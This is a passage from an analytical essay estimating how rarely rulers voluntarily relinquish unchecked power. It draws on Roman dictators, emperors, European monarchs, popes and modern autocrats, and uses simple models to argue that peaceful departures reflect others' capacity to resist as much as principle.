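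The two sources also date the end of a regime differently. In *Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions*, Geddes, Wright and Frantz count an election as ending an autocratic regime only if someone other than the incumbent or his allies wins and takes office. By that rule, Taiwan's old regime lasted until 2000, while Treisman dates the country's main democratization to 1992.

These and other problems pull the estimate in different directions:

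| Problem | Effect on the 6 percent |
|---|---|
| "Fewer than a quarter" is an upper limit | Too high |
| The deliberate share was lower after 1963 than in the nineteenth century | Too high |
| Many deliberate cases involved occupation, foreign pressure or deadlock | Too high as a measure of free choice |
| Personalist regimes are less likely than others to give way to democracy | Too high for personalist rulers |
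| Dictators still in power are missing | Probably too high |
| Ruling parties that democratize and keep winning do not count as ousted | Too low |
| Some reformers, such as Juan Carlos, fall under "mistake" | Too low |
| Rulers who freely hand power to another autocrat are missing | Too low as a measure of relinquishment |
| Treisman's deliberate share runs from 14 to 31 percent | Anywhere from 3.5 to 8 percent |

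As a measure of how often a single unchecked ruler freely chose to share power, the estimate is probably too high. The overestimates seem to outweigh the underestimates, but nobody can calculate the size of each error from the published totals. Autocrats last about seven years on average, so 6 percent of departures comes to less than 1 percent of autocrats per year.

The 6 percent is close to the strict rate of about 5 percent from the Council's list of dictators, but the two figures count different acts, so the match does not confirm either one. Frederick VII shared his power and kept his throne, so he would count toward the 6 percent but fail a test that requires a ruler to leave. A general who retired and left another general in full control might pass that test, but he would not count as having chosen democracy.

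## Roman dictators, emperors, kings and popes counted in full

The modern estimates depend heavily on which rulers researchers chose to include. Historians can avoid that choice for some older offices because they know the names of nearly everyone who held them. But the evidence on whether each holder could have stayed in office is often a few sentences written centuries later.

### The early Roman dictators

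Two consuls, elected by the citizens each year, normally headed the Roman Republic. In an emergency, the Senate could ask one of them to appoint a dictator, who took charge until he had dealt with the crisis, but by most accounts for no more than six months.

Devereaux (2022), in *Collections*, counts about 85 such dictatorships between 501 and 202 BC, held by about 70 men. Mark Wilson also finds at least 85 in *Dictator*, his detailed history of the office. None of these men seized control of the state. A review of *Dictator* (2022) mentions only one dictator in 66 cases who tried to stay beyond his mandate. The 66 are presumably the cases with enough evidence to judge. In about 98 percent of them, therefore, the dictator complied, and Cincinnatus was unusual only in how quickly he resigned.

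The exception was probably Lucius Manlius. In 363 BC a consul appointed him to hammer a nail into a temple wall, a ritual meant to end a plague, but he began raising troops for a war. The tribunes, whose job was to protect ordinary citizens, united against him until he resigned, and one of them prosecuted him the next year.

Historians disagree about what counted as leaving on time. Vervaet (2018), in *The Date, Modalities and Legacy of Sulla's Abdication of His Dictatorship*, accepts the six-month limit for dictators who commanded armies, but says the Senate or the people could extend it. Wilson doubts that the limit outlasted the first few dictators, because some later ones served longer. He thinks the real rule was to resign once the task was complete. Díaz Fernández (2023), in *Mark B. Wilson, Dictator. The Evolution of the Roman Dictatorship*, stresses that in Wilson's account this rule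 rested on custom and trust, not law. The 98 percent is therefore the share of dictators who kept to their task, and the share who left within six months would be somewhat lower.

These dictators never had unchecked power, so they could not have given it up. Devereaux points out that the other officials stayed in office, that a dictator could not make laws without an assembly's vote, and that the tribunes could obstruct him. His soldiers were citizens who served under him too briefly to become more loyal to him than to Rome. Devereaux considers these dictators, if anything, weaker than most modern prime ministers. Priests could also end a dictatorship by finding a fault in the appointment ritual, and at least five dictators resigned for that reason.

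Many dictators had little power to give up. Consuls appointed about a third of the known dictators only to hold elections, perform religious rites or, in one case, fill the Senate after Hannibal had killed many of its members at Cannae. Key to Umbria's *Roman Republic* cites Wilson's list of 12 dictators between 300 and 220 BC, only one of whom appears to have commanded an army as dictator. Easton argues in a thesis that none of the dictators of the Second Samnite War, in the late fourth century BC, outranked the consuls.

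Any estimate of how often people gave up unchecked power should therefore exclude the early dictators. At most they showed restraint, and their office gave them few ways to do otherwise.

### How reliable the early lists are

The total includes early names that are less certain. Key to Umbria gives 38 recorded dictatorships for 363 to 300 BC and 24 for the next century, which leaves about 23 of the total from before 363 BC. Even the last of those came about 160 years before Fabius Pictor wrote his history.

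Later entries have problems too. An official list from the time of Augustus includes four years between 333 and 301 BC in which a dictator supposedly governed without any consuls. If those years were real, four dictators held power for about twice the traditional limit. But Livy omits them, and most historians think someone invented them to make the chronology work. Livy could not establish whether the dictator of 322 BC had led an army or only given the starting signal at the chariot races because another official was ill. He blamed this uncertainty on families who exaggerated their ancestors' careers.

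Díaz Fernández notes that most of the surviving accounts were written long after the early dictatorships, and that Sulla and Caesar influenced how their writers portrayed earlier dictators. The accounts therefore probably make the early dictators look more powerful than they were.

The conclusion that none of the early dictators seized the state is much more reliable than the individual stories about them. A dictator who kept power would have ended the yearly elections, and the Romans kept electing officials, apart from a few disputed years. Excluding every case before 363 BC would also make little difference to the compliance rate, which would stay well above 90 percent.

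### Sulla and Caesar

Rome had no dictators between 202 BC and 82 BC, when Sulla revived the title after winning a civil war and capturing the city. His soldiers were killing thousands of his opponents when an assembly passed the law that made him dictator. Devereaux regards Sulla's dictatorship as a new office with an old name.

| | Early dictators | Sulla | Caesar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appointment | By a consul | By a law, under threat from his army | By a law that an ally proposed |
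| Time limit | End of the task, or six months | None | Repeated terms, then none |
| Making laws | Needed an assembly's vote | By decree | By decree |
| Tribunes | Could obstruct him | Had no power over him | Faced threats of violence |
| Army | Commanded for a few months | Commanded for more than five years | Commanded for about nine years |
| End | Resigned | Resigned | Assassinated |

Vervaet argues that only Sulla could decide when his task was complete, and that he could easily have made himself dictator for life. Historians agree that he chose to resign, though they date it anywhere from the middle of 81 BC to the summer of 79. The Greek historian Appian was amazed that Sulla had handed power to the people he had tyrannized instead of to a son. Vervaet thinks Sulla always meant to resign, because his mandate was to restore the Republic and then step down. That would make his resignation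 less surprising, but it would still count as giving up unchecked power, since nobody could have held him to the mandate.

Sulla probably passes all four tests, though it is less clear whether he kept indirect control. Men he had promoted dominated the Senate, and he had settled in Italy tens of thousands of his veterans, who would presumably have fought for him. But Plutarch reports that voters elected a consul for 78 BC whom Sulla opposed, and Devereaux notes that Sulla's former lieutenants began dismantling his reforms before he died that year.

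Caesar was dictator several times from 49 BC and became dictator for life early in 44, weeks before his assassination. Wilson suggests that the title meant he would stay for as long as he saw fit, so he might eventually have resigned. He had not resigned when he died, so he counts as a ruler who kept power.

One of the two men who took the title gave up power, but counting only those two would be misleading. Cinna, Antony, Lepidus and Octavian also ruled Rome by force between 87 and 27 BC, alone or jointly, and none of them gave up power willingly. Including them lowers the rate from one in two to one in six.

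### Emperors

Octavian became Augustus, the first emperor. In 27 BC he ceremonially returned his powers to the Senate and people, but he kept command of most of the legions and ruled until he died 40 years later. Vervaet thinks Augustus had learned from Sulla's exit, but unlike Sulla, Augustus never retired to private life.

*Power laws in the Roman Empire* (Ramos, Costa and colleagues, 2021) reports Saleh's count of the 69 emperors from Augustus to Theodosius, who died in AD 395. Forty-three (62 percent) died by murder, by suicide or in battle. Only Diocletian and Maximian, who both abdicated in AD 305, have a serious claim to have left office voluntarily. Vitellius tried to abdicate in AD 69 as an enemy army approached, but his supporters refused to let him.

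Diocletian had ruled for 20 years and had recently been very ill when he abdicated. Lactantius, a Christian writer who hated him for persecuting Christians, claimed that Galerius, Diocletian's junior colleague, had threatened civil war. If that is true, Diocletian fails the test of whether he could have stayed in power, but he clearly passes the others. He refused an invitation to return in 308, and when a later emperor exiled his daughter, he asked for her back without success.

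Maximian abdicated because Diocletian pressed him to, returned to power within two years, and died after trying to seize it again in 310. So one of the 69 emperors (1.4 percent) gave up power voluntarily, and possibly none did.

Ramos and colleagues extend the data to 175 emperors by adding those of the eastern empire, which lasted until 1453. About 43 percent of the added emperors died violently. Several retired to monasteries, usually when a rival was close to taking the capital. Isaac I Komnenos, who gave up the throne in 1059, more plausibly did so by choice, but he believed he was dying. Counting him would bring the number of voluntary abdications to two among 175 emperors, or about 1 percent.

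Many emperors had little time to abdicate, so the low share does not prove that they were less willing to leave than modern autocrats. Ramos and colleagues found that the danger to an emperor was greatest just after he took power and then declined for about 13 years. Modern autocrats resigned in favor of heirs at a rate of roughly 1 percent per year. If emperors had abdicated at that rate, we would expect about four abdications in the 421 years to AD 395, and the chance of seeing one or none would be about 8 percent.

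### European monarchs

The criminologist Manuel Eisner studied 1,513 monarchs who reigned in 45 European monarchies between 600 and 1800, according to the University of Cambridge. About 22 percent of them died violently, and 15 percent were murdered. About ten monarchs were murdered for every 1,000 years of reign.

Kokkonen and Sundell's *Delivering Stability* (2014) covers 961 monarchs in 42 European states between 1000 and 1800. It finds that rulers were less likely to lose the throne under primogeniture, where the eldest son inherits. An heir much younger than the king has less reason to seize the throne than a brother of about the king's age, who may die before inheriting it. Nobles also have less reason to plot when they know who will rule next. Broadstreet's *How Medieval and Early Modern Monarchies Cheated Death* reports longer reigns and fewer coups under primogeniture in a sample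 of 27 monarchies.

Few kings abdicated, although primogeniture should also have made it easier by giving them a known successor, usually their own son. Eisner's murder rate for European monarchs works out at about 1 percent per year, roughly the rate at which modern autocrats hand over power. If the monarchs had abdicated that often, there would have been roughly 230 abdications, about as many as there were murders. There are a few dozen well-known abdications at most, and many of those were forced.

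The share of monarchs who abdicated varies widely between countries. According to IamExpat's *Most Googled*, a popular article on the Dutch monarchy, four of more than 60 English monarchs abdicated in the past 1,200 years, compared with four of the six Dutch monarchs before the current king.

The English four are presumably Edward II, Richard II, James II and Edward VIII, and none passes the tests. Rivals forced out the two medieval kings, Parliament treated James's flight from an invasion as an abdication, and Edward VIII had no power to govern. The count starts too late to include several Anglo-Saxon kings who left their thrones for a monastery or a pilgrimage, such as Ine of Wessex in 726 and Eadberht of Northumbria in 758. They may be better examples, but little evidence survives about whether anyone pressured them to leave.

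Of the four Dutch monarchs who abdicated, only William I had much personal power. He abdicated in 1840, shortly after a constitutional revision made his ministers more accountable and while his plan to marry a Catholic was causing outrage. The other three were queens who reigned under elected governments in the twentieth and twenty-first centuries.

Abdication is now common among monarchs with little power. The Conversation's *Queen Margrethe II is the first Danish monarch to abdicate* notes that Denmark had gone 900 years without an abdication, and links recent ones in Belgium, Luxembourg and the Netherlands to the fact that those monarchies are constitutional. Elizabeth Shell, a journalist at the American broadcaster PBS, counted at least 36 royal abdications worldwide between 1900 and 2014. Her list includes Juan Carlos of Spain, who gave up most of his real power in the 1970s but kept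 the crown until 2014, when he passed it to his son.

A few monarchs abdicated while they still had great power. Christina of Sweden did so in 1654, when she was 27. Charles V gave up Spain, the Netherlands and the Holy Roman Empire in stages from 1555, although severe gout had made ruling difficult. Victor Amadeus II of Sardinia, who abdicated in 1730, also counts, although he tried to take back the throne the next year and his son locked him up.

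Nobody can calculate a reliable rate from examples like these. If 20 of Kokkonen and Sundell's 961 monarchs passed all four tests, the rate would be about 2 percent, but the figure of 20 is a guess and may be too high.

### Popes

Francis, who died in 2025, was the 266th pope on the Vatican's official list. Under church law no one may judge a pope, and for more than a thousand years popes also ruled a large part of Italy. In practice, kings, emperors and cardinals often limited what popes could do.

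The Conversation describes Benedict XVI, who resigned in 2013, as the first pope to step down voluntarily since Celestine V in 1294. Benedict said a man of his age was no longer suited to the office. He still lived in the Vatican, but Francis governed the Church and reversed some of his predecessor's decisions, so Benedict passes the tests.

Celestine was a hermit of about 80 when the cardinals chose him to end a two-year deadlock. He resigned after five months. He also counts as having given up unchecked power, although he depended heavily on the king of Naples and may never have had much control of the Church.

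Gregory XII fails because he had to resign in 1415. Three men claimed to be pope at that time, and a church council removed or outlasted all of them in order to elect a single replacement. Older cases are more doubtful:

- Pontian resigned in 235 after the Roman authorities had exiled him to Sardinia.
- John XVIII may have retired to a monastery in 1009, but the evidence is thin.
- Benedict IX sold the papacy to his godfather in 1045 and later took it back.
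- The godfather, Gregory VI, resigned in 1046 under pressure from the German king Henry III.

Two clear cases in 266 make a rate of 0.8 percent, and including John XVIII raises it to 1.1 percent. Leaving out the 30 or so popes who served before Constantine legalized Christianity, when they led a persecuted minority, barely changes either figure. (The official list also counts Benedict IX three times, because he held the office on three separate occasions.)

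### Why dictators left and popes stayed

| Office | Holders | Passed the four tests | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early dictators, 501–202 BC | about 85 terms | none had unchecked power | not applicable |
| Men who ruled Rome by force, 87–27 BC | 6 | Sulla | 17% |
| Roman emperors to AD 395 | 69 | Diocletian, with some doubt | 1.4% |
| English monarchs, last 1,200 years | more than 60 | none | 0% |
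| European monarchs, 1000–1800 | 961 | perhaps 20, a guess | about 2% |
| Popes to 2025 | 266 | Celestine V and Benedict XVI | 0.8% |

The rates for emperors, kings and popes are all below the strict rate of about 5 percent for modern dictators. One of the 69 emperors gave up power, so the true rate for emperors could be as high as 8 percent. The true rate for popes is unlikely to be above 3 percent.

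Length of office explains part of the contrast with the early dictators. A dictator who resigned after three months usually gave up at most three more, while a king who abdicated at 40 might give up 25 years. Devereaux adds that leaving early earned a dictator a reputation for public spirit, which was worth more to him than a few extra weeks in office. He could use that reputation to win other offices, whereas a retired pope had no other office to seek.

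Rulers did not step down just because institutions could carry on without them. For most of its history the Church has had cardinals ready to elect a new pope, yet hardly any pope has resigned. Romans expected a dictator to leave when his work was done, while Catholics expected a pope to stay until he died, and nearly all dictators and popes did what people expected. The Dutch queens' abdications suggest that such expectations can change, though the queens had much less to lose than a medieval pope.

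There was no comparable system for replacing emperors. Diocletian had to create one, in which two junior emperors would succeed two senior ones, but it collapsed into civil war soon after he abdicated.

A dictator whose army was loyal to him could stay in power, but he did not always do so. Sulla and Caesar both had such armies, and only Sulla resigned. Both had marched on Rome before becoming dictator, so the danger came more from their long military commands, which the early dictators lacked, than from the title.

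Emperors risked a violent death if they stayed in power, but retirement was dangerous too. Anyone who wanted to overthrow the new ruler could rally support around the old one, so a successor had good reason to lock him up or kill him. Celestine V wanted only to go back to being a hermit, but his successor, Boniface VIII, confined him in a castle until he died. Diocletian lived out his retirement in his palace, but after his death the emperor Licinius had Diocletian's wife and daughter executed. Early dictators, by contrast, were expected to resign and went back to the Senate when they did.

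## Whether restraint depended on others who could resist

Nearly all the early Roman dictators left office on time, and they served alongside consuls, tribunes and citizen soldiers who could have stopped them from staying. Emperors had loyal armies, and hardly any gave up power. This fits the idea that rulers give up power mainly when others could make it difficult or dangerous to stay. If that is right, a ruler's peaceful departure is stronger evidence that others could resist him than it is of his character.

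*Self-Enforcing Democracy* (Fearon 2006, working paper; revised version published 2011) traces the idea back at least to John Locke. Liberal theorists since Locke have not relied on virtuous leaders, because power is tempting and any faction can convince itself that it is right to keep its rivals out. No outside authority can hold a ruler to a promise to leave, so a large part of the public has to be willing to protest or rebel if he stays, and he has to know it.

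### How other people can make a ruler leave

People's ability to resist a ruler depends on whether they act together as well as on how many of them there are. Weingast (1997), in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law*, models this as a coordination problem in which a ruler needs the support of at least one of two groups. The ruler can take property from the first group and share it with the second. The first group would lose if it resisted alone, and the second has little reason to risk helping because it gains from the seizure.

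The ruler can't do this if each group treats an attack on the other as an attack on itself. Each has a reason to help if it expects to need the other's help later. But they must agree on what counts as an attack, which is hard when they want different things from the government. A constitution can help by listing what counts. If the ruler expects both groups to defend the constitution, he obeys its limits out of self-interest, and Weingast calls such limits self-enforcing. Weingast applies the argument to England's Glorious Revolution of 1688. The Tories had supported the crown while it attacked the Whigs, but James II then turned on the Tories as well. The two parties joined to replace him and set out in a Declaration of Rights what no later king could do.

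Fearon adds that citizens often cannot tell whether a ruler has cheated everyone or only them. In his model, a ruler divides part of a fixed sum among the citizens and keeps the rest. Any citizen can protest at some harm to herself, but the ruler falls only if enough others join in. Suppose it takes 200 of 1,000 citizens to remove him. Someone who expects only 50 others to protest would suffer that harm for nothing, so she stays at home, as does everyone else who expects the same. If citizens see only their own share and small protests go unnoticed, the ruler can keep everything.

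Regular elections make coordination much easier. If the ruler cancels a vote or rigs it blatantly, everyone sees it at the same time and knows that others have seen it too. The result also combines what each citizen knows about how well he has governed. Without elections, citizens with imperfect information would sometimes have to rebel against a ruler who had done nothing wrong, because otherwise the threat would not keep rulers honest. With elections, a ruler who loses can leave quietly because he expects a rebellion if he stays. (A term limit can serve as a similar signal, as when crowds stormed Paraguay's Congress in 2017.)

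In the model, the rebellion never happens as long as everyone understands the signal. A historian of such a country would see only that the ruler lost an election and left office, and might well credit his character rather than the threat of rebellion.

The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue that elites share power to prevent revolutions. In their models, which Fearon summarizes, the poor can mobilize in some years but not in others. A rich elite facing unrest can promise to redistribute income, but the poor know that it can break the promise once the unrest passes. Democracy is harder to reverse, so the elite accepts it to avoid a revolution that would leave it even worse off. Fearon objects that this explains why policy would follow the wishes of the poor, but not why anyone would hold elections, since a dictator who set the same taxes would serve them just as well. Treisman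 finds that fear of revolution fits only about 5 percent of democratizations, which also suggests that democratization does not usually happen this way.

Fearon also restates an argument by the political scientist Adam Przeworski, who compares what a party can win by voting with what it can win by fighting. Let f be a party's chance of winning a fight for permanent control, d the share of the country's wealth that the fight would destroy, and w the party's chance of winning each election. It prefers elections if:

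w ≥ (1 − d)f

If f is 90 percent and d is 20 percent, the party accepts elections only if it expects to win at least 72 percent of them. If it is certain to win the fight, the minimum rises to 80 percent. If the fight would also destroy nothing, it accepts elections only when it is certain to win every one. A party in that position has something close to unchecked power and no self-interested reason to share it.

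These theories are mostly about the public, but a dictator usually has more to fear from his own allies. In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule*, Svolik examined 303 dictators who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. Regime insiders removed 205 of them, popular uprisings removed 32, and 30 stepped down under public pressure to democratize.

Most dictators cannot govern without generals, party officials or other powerful supporters. Svolik argues that only these allies' threat to replace a dictator can stop him from taking more power at their expense. But the allies can't be sure that a rebellion would succeed, and they could be killed if it failed. A dictator may therefore get away with one small grab for power, which makes the next one safer. The few who continue this way long enough become what Svolik calls established autocrats, whose allies can no longer credibly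 threaten them. Joseph Stalin, Saddam Hussein and Muammar Qaddafi all reached that point. Stalin ruled until he had a fatal stroke, a foreign army overthrew Saddam, and a popular uprising ended Qaddafi's rule.

Formal rules alone do little to stop this process. Meng reports in *Constraining Dictatorship* that 93 percent of autocracies had constitutions between 1946 and 2008. She argues that a rule restrains a dictator only when it gives real power to someone else. A vice president or defense minister who keeps his job for years can build his own following, and others in the elite then know whom to support if the dictator breaks his promises.

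### When a ruler does better by leaving

A simple model shows how these threats could affect a ruler's decision. Let S be the value to him of staying in power securely, L the value of leaving safely, P the value of losing power to an overthrow, and q the chance that resistance succeeds if he stays. He leaves if:

L ≥ (1 − q)S + qP

The same condition can be written as a threshold for q:

q ≥ (S − L) / (S − P)

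Suppose S is 100, L is 40 and P is −50. The threshold is then 60/150, so he leaves once resistance has a 40 percent chance of success. If leaving is dangerous and L is only 10, he stays until q reaches 60 percent. The table keeps S at 100 and varies the other two values.

| Situation | L | P | He leaves once q reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe retirement | 40 | −50 | 0.4 |
| Dangerous retirement | 10 | −50 | 0.6 |
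| Safe and honored retirement | 70 | −50 | 0.2 |
| Safe retirement, very harsh treatment if overthrown | 40 | −200 | 0.2 |
| Equally harsh treatment either way | −50 | −50 | 1.0 |

The last two rows show that the threat of punishment can give a ruler a reason to leave or a reason to stay. He has more reason to leave if doing so lets him escape punishment. If he expects the same punishment whether he leaves or is overthrown, staying until the end won't make it worse.

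At q = 0 the condition becomes L ≥ S, so a ruler leaves only if he would rather be out of power. He might be tired or think it wrong to stay, but nobody can make staying worse for him.

The q in this formula is the ruler's own estimate, which may be badly wrong. Augusto Pinochet probably would not have held Chile's 1988 plebiscite if he had known that he would lose it and that his junta would then refuse to keep him in power. A ruler's opponents have to guess too. Sudduth and Bell (2018), in *The Rise Predicts the Fall*, point out that people in dictatorships hide their loyalties and that weak rulers stage the same parades as strong ones. East Germany's government hid the opinion polls that showed its support collapsing.

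How a ruler came to power is a more reliable sign of strength, because it is hard to fake. Sudduth and Bell estimate that rivals were three to five times less likely to force out leaders who had overthrown an entire regime than leaders who had taken power irregularly within an existing one. The advantage fades as alliances change, and it does not protect a ruler from assassins. Still, the finding suggests that resistance to a ruler who has just won a war is especially unlikely to succeed, so victorious generals who gave up power deserve a closer look.

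### What happens to rulers who leave

How much a ruler gains or loses by leaving office depends heavily on how successors treat former rulers. Goemans and colleagues recorded what happened to leaders in the year after they lost office.

| How they left | Unpunished | Exile | Prison | Death | Leaders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular exit | 93% | 5% | 2% | 0.2% | 1,893 |
| Irregular exit | 19% | 43% | 18% | 20% | 567 |
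| Removal by another state | 22% | 54% | 22% | 1% | 72 |

This table may make leaving by the rules look safer than it is for a ruler with unchecked power. Most of the regular exits were probably by democratic leaders, who had little to fear. Rulers who expect prison also tend to stay until someone drives them out, so the ones who leave peacefully may be those who were safe anyway. The table counts only punishment within a year of leaving office, so Goemans and colleagues record none for Pinochet, whom British police arrested in London in 1998. *Retirement Planning for Dictators* (Tanaka 2016) cites a worse figure for dictators alone: 47 percent of those who lost power between 1946 and 2004 faced exile, prison or death.

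Successors punish former dictators out of fear as well as revenge. Debs (2010) argues that a ruler who is good at using violence cannot convince his successor that he will never use it again, so the skills that kept him in power make him dangerous to leave alive. In *Living by the Sword and Dying by the Sword?* (2016), Debs adds that this danger is smaller in a democracy, where military skill matters less in the contest for office. That gives military dictators in particular a selfish reason to hand power to voters rather than another general.

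According to Chicago Policy Review's *What Makes Military Dictators Transition Out of Dictatorships?* (2017), Debs found that when another dictatorship followed, 28 of 203 military dictators (14 percent) and 21 of 275 other dictators (8 percent) died at the hands of their successors. When democracy followed, none of the 96 dictators (51 military and 45 other) did. About ten of them would have died at the rates seen when another dictatorship followed, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference. But some of them may have allowed democracy only because they had already secured their own safety.

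Democracy is also less safe for outgoing rulers than it appears from a count of killings alone. In the 56 transitions to democracy that Goemans and colleagues list between 1974 and 2004, ten outgoing rulers went into exile and six went to prison. They included Manuel Noriega of Panama and Ferdinand Marcos of the Philippines, neither of whom had intended to leave.

Opponents who promise a ruler safety can break their word as easily as a chosen successor can. Albertus and Menaldo (2014), in *Dealing with Dictators*, point out that politicians who had no part in the deal have even less reason to keep it. They therefore think Qaddafi was not irrational to refuse offers of asylum in 2011, even though Libyans killed him a few months later.

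Some dictators have solved this problem by writing the next government's constitution. Albertus and Menaldo studied transitions from 1875 to 2004 and found that severe punishment was less likely where a dictatorship's constitution stayed in force. Pinochet's constitution gave members of the old regime seats in the Senate and let the military choose its own commanders. South Africa's 1993 constitution kept the National Party, which had run apartheid, in a coalition government and protected the jobs of soldiers, police and civil servants.

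But arrangements like these work by leaving the old rulers with some of their power. A guarantee strong enough for a dictator to trust may also leave him with indirect control, and he would then fail the test of keeping none. This is a serious problem for anyone trying to persuade a ruler to leave.

Paying leaders to leave avoids that problem. Tanaka describes the Mo Ibrahim Prize, which gives elected African leaders who govern honestly and leave peacefully $5 million over ten years, plus $200,000 a year for life. But a dictator can steal far more than $5 million, and the prize does not protect him from his successor.

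### Washington in 1783 and 1796

George Washington resigned as commander of the Continental Army in December 1783, but his best chance to seize power had come nine months earlier. The war was almost over, and Congress had failed to pay the officers camped at Newburgh, New York. An anonymous letter urged them not to disband until they were paid. Washington called them together, condemned the letter, and persuaded them to trust Congress. In 1782, he had rebuked Colonel Lewis Nicola for suggesting that Washington become king.

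If Washington had sided with the officers, Congress could not have stopped him. In June 1783 a few hundred mutinous soldiers surrounded its meeting place in Philadelphia, and its members fled to New Jersey. But defeating Congress would not have given him control of the country. The thirteen states had their own governments, taxes and militias. To feed and pay his army, he would have had to take food and money from them by force, across territory that the British army had failed to hold.

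Washington knew how difficult that would be. He had spent eight years pleading with the states for men, food and money, and soldiers from Pennsylvania and New Jersey had mutinied in 1781. He could not have been sure that men who wanted their pay would fight their neighbors to make him a ruler, and by the time he resigned, most of the army had gone home. Resistance therefore had a chance of success well above zero, perhaps high enough to deter a purely selfish general.

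Yet nothing in his conduct suggests that he was waiting for better odds. He could have used the officers' anger to bargain with Congress for a permanent command, but he did not. In December 1776, when the war was going badly, Congress had given him sweeping powers for six months, which he used cautiously and let lapse. Leaving was also unusually attractive to him, because he had a large estate he missed, no successor who wanted him dead, and enormous public admiration. These advantages would lower the threshold in the model even for a man without principles.

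Washington's refusal of a third term as president is weaker evidence. In 1796 the Constitution set no limit on reelection, and he would almost certainly have won. But the office was limited, since he would have had to face the electors again four years later, Congress controlled the budget, and the army had only a few thousand men. He was 64 and tired of newspaper attacks, and he had wanted to retire four years earlier. He died in 1799, so he would not have held the office for long in any case.

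Washington did give up power. John Adams governed without him, though Adams brought him back to command a new army in 1798, and Washington insisted on choosing its senior generals. His conduct in 1796 therefore shows restraint, but Newburgh is better evidence of his character. Neither episode shows what he would have done if nobody could have resisted him.

Washington's example may also have made later presidents easier to resist. Two terms became the expected maximum, and when supporters of Ulysses Grant talked about a third term in 1875, the House of Representatives condemned the idea by a large majority. The limit Washington had chosen to follow had become the kind of shared line that Weingast thinks people need in order to resist together.

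### The king of Bhutan

Jigme Singye Wangchuck's case is harder to explain by fear. He inherited the throne of Bhutan as a teenager in 1972 and soon increased his power by taking back the royal veto and abolishing the vote of confidence that his father had introduced, according to *The History of Institutional Change in the Kingdom of Bhutan* (Gallenkamp, 2011). But in 1998 he handed executive power to ministers elected by the National Assembly and restored the Assembly's right to remove a king. He ordered work on a constitution in 2001 and abdicated in favor of his son in December 2006. Bhutan held its first general election in March 2008.

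Hardly anyone in Bhutan had asked the king to give up power. Sinpeng's *Democracy from Above* describes officials who repeatedly begged him to reconsider and ordinary people who were grieved and frightened by his decision. The country had a small middle class, little industry and no strong opposition. The king said that hereditary rule would sooner or later give Bhutan "a King of dubious character", however carefully the royal family raised its children.

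In *Democratization by decree*, Turner, Chuki and Tshering find most of the usual explanations of democratization unconvincing for Bhutan. Kinga, a Bhutanese scholar and politician, argues that these theories attribute democratization to rebellion, invasion or economic crisis and leave out leadership. Bhutan was peaceful, and its economy was growing quickly.

*Shifting Tides in South Asia*, an article in the Journal of Democracy, is less flattering to the monarchy, arguing that it acted prudently under pressure from Bhutanese society and from a region dominated by India and China. The king had reasons to worry about the long run. His father had faced dangerous opposition within the elite in the 1960s. Neighboring Sikkim, also a small Buddhist monarchy, lost its throne and its independence to India in 1975, after immigration from Nepal had left its native population in the minority. Gallenkamp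 thinks the king's policies from the 1980s onward were shaped by his wish to avoid a hostile elite or a popular revolt, but finds no pressure behind the reforms of 1998.

Events in Nepal could have hastened the abdication. In April 2006, eight months before Wangchuck stepped down, mass protests forced King Gyanendra to give up direct rule. Those protests cannot explain the reforms of 1998 or the order to write a constitution, which came years earlier. But protests had also forced an earlier king of Nepal to accept a constitutional monarchy in 1990, so Wangchuck had already seen that a king who delayed reform could be forced into it.

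Sinpeng combines the two views by calling the decision "pre-emptive." On that reading, the king believed that absolute monarchy would end eventually and preferred to end it in peace. In the model, even a distant risk could be enough, because a beloved king can expect a safe and honored retirement. L might therefore be 70, and he would leave once he thought his dynasty had a 20 percent chance of falling. The risk to Wangchuck himself could have been close to zero in 2006 while the risk to his grandchildren was much higher.

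His family also kept much of its influence. His son became king, and both parties in the 2008 election promised to continue royal policies. Sinpeng wrote that year that the monarchy had given up its rule on paper but kept its power. But voters have since replaced the governing party several times, and the constitution requires a king to retire at 65 and lets parliament remove him sooner if a referendum approves.

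The king also met no resistance because many of those with the strongest reasons to oppose him were outside Bhutan when he began to share power. About 100,000 people, mostly of Nepali origin, had fled or been evicted between 1989 and 1992, after a census meant to find illegal immigrants led to violent conflict. Given these events, his willingness to give up power does not show that he had used it well.

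Even so, Bhutan is the strongest case here of a ruler giving up power without immediate pressure. Wangchuck could probably have ruled until he died, but he gave others the legal means to remove his family. It is unclear how much he was thinking of his country and how much of his dynasty.

### Nyerere and Sulla

Julius Nyerere led Tanzania from independence and retired in 1985 without public demand that he go. Meng contrasts him with Ahmed Sékou Touré, who ruled Guinea until he died in 1984. Both were founding presidents who governed through a single party and held elections on schedule. But under Nyerere, the constitution gained term limits and a clear order of succession, and senior ministers kept their posts long enough to become powerful. Touré had no term limit, and he replaced his defense ministers often and went long periods without one. After his death, the army seized power and abolished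 his party.

Tanzania's elite was therefore better able to resist its president, which fits the theory that restraint depends on resistance. But Nyerere had helped to create those limits. He may have wanted them or been too weak to refuse them. His soldiers mutinied in 1964, and he needed British troops to stop them. He also left gradually, staying on as chairman of the ruling party until 1990, and he had loyal officers throughout the security services. His retirement is better evidence that a ruler can choose to strengthen other people than that a ruler will give up power nobody can take from him.

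Sulla controlled Rome much more completely, but he still had some reason for caution. The young general Pompey had refused to disband his army and had pressed Sulla into granting him a triumph, a victory parade. Another general, Sertorius, had begun a rebellion in Spain.

Neither was close to overthrowing him, so fear probably does not explain why Sulla left. But retirement was unusually safe for him. Few people who had ruled so violently could have risked walking the streets without guards, as he did. Besides his veterans, he had some 10,000 former slaves in the city whom he had freed, according to Appian. Appian also says that a young man once followed the retired dictator home, shouting insults, and Sulla put up with it.

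### Why the record cannot separate principle from fear

In these cases, a ruler's own wishes and other people's capacity to resist often pointed in the same direction. Adding one more term to the model shows how much that matters. Let D be the value a ruler places on giving up power because he thinks it is right. With the original values of S, L and P, he leaves if:

D ≥ 60 − 150q

If q is 0.5, every ruler leaves, even one who cares nothing for principle, so we can't infer anything about D from his leaving. If q is 0.3, a ruler who leaves must have a D of at least 15. Leaving proves that D is at least 60 only if q is 0.

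In each of two hypothetical groups of 100 rulers, 90 have a D of zero. In the first group, the other ten all have a D of 30. In the second, eight have a D of 30 and two have a D of 60.

| Chance that resistance succeeds (q) | First group: rulers who leave | Second group: rulers who leave |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.3 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.2 | 10 | 10 |
| 0 | 0 | 2 |

Someone with data only on rulers whose q was 0.2 or more could not tell the groups apart, however many rulers she studied. She would not know whether zero or 2 percent of rulers would give up power that was completely unchecked.

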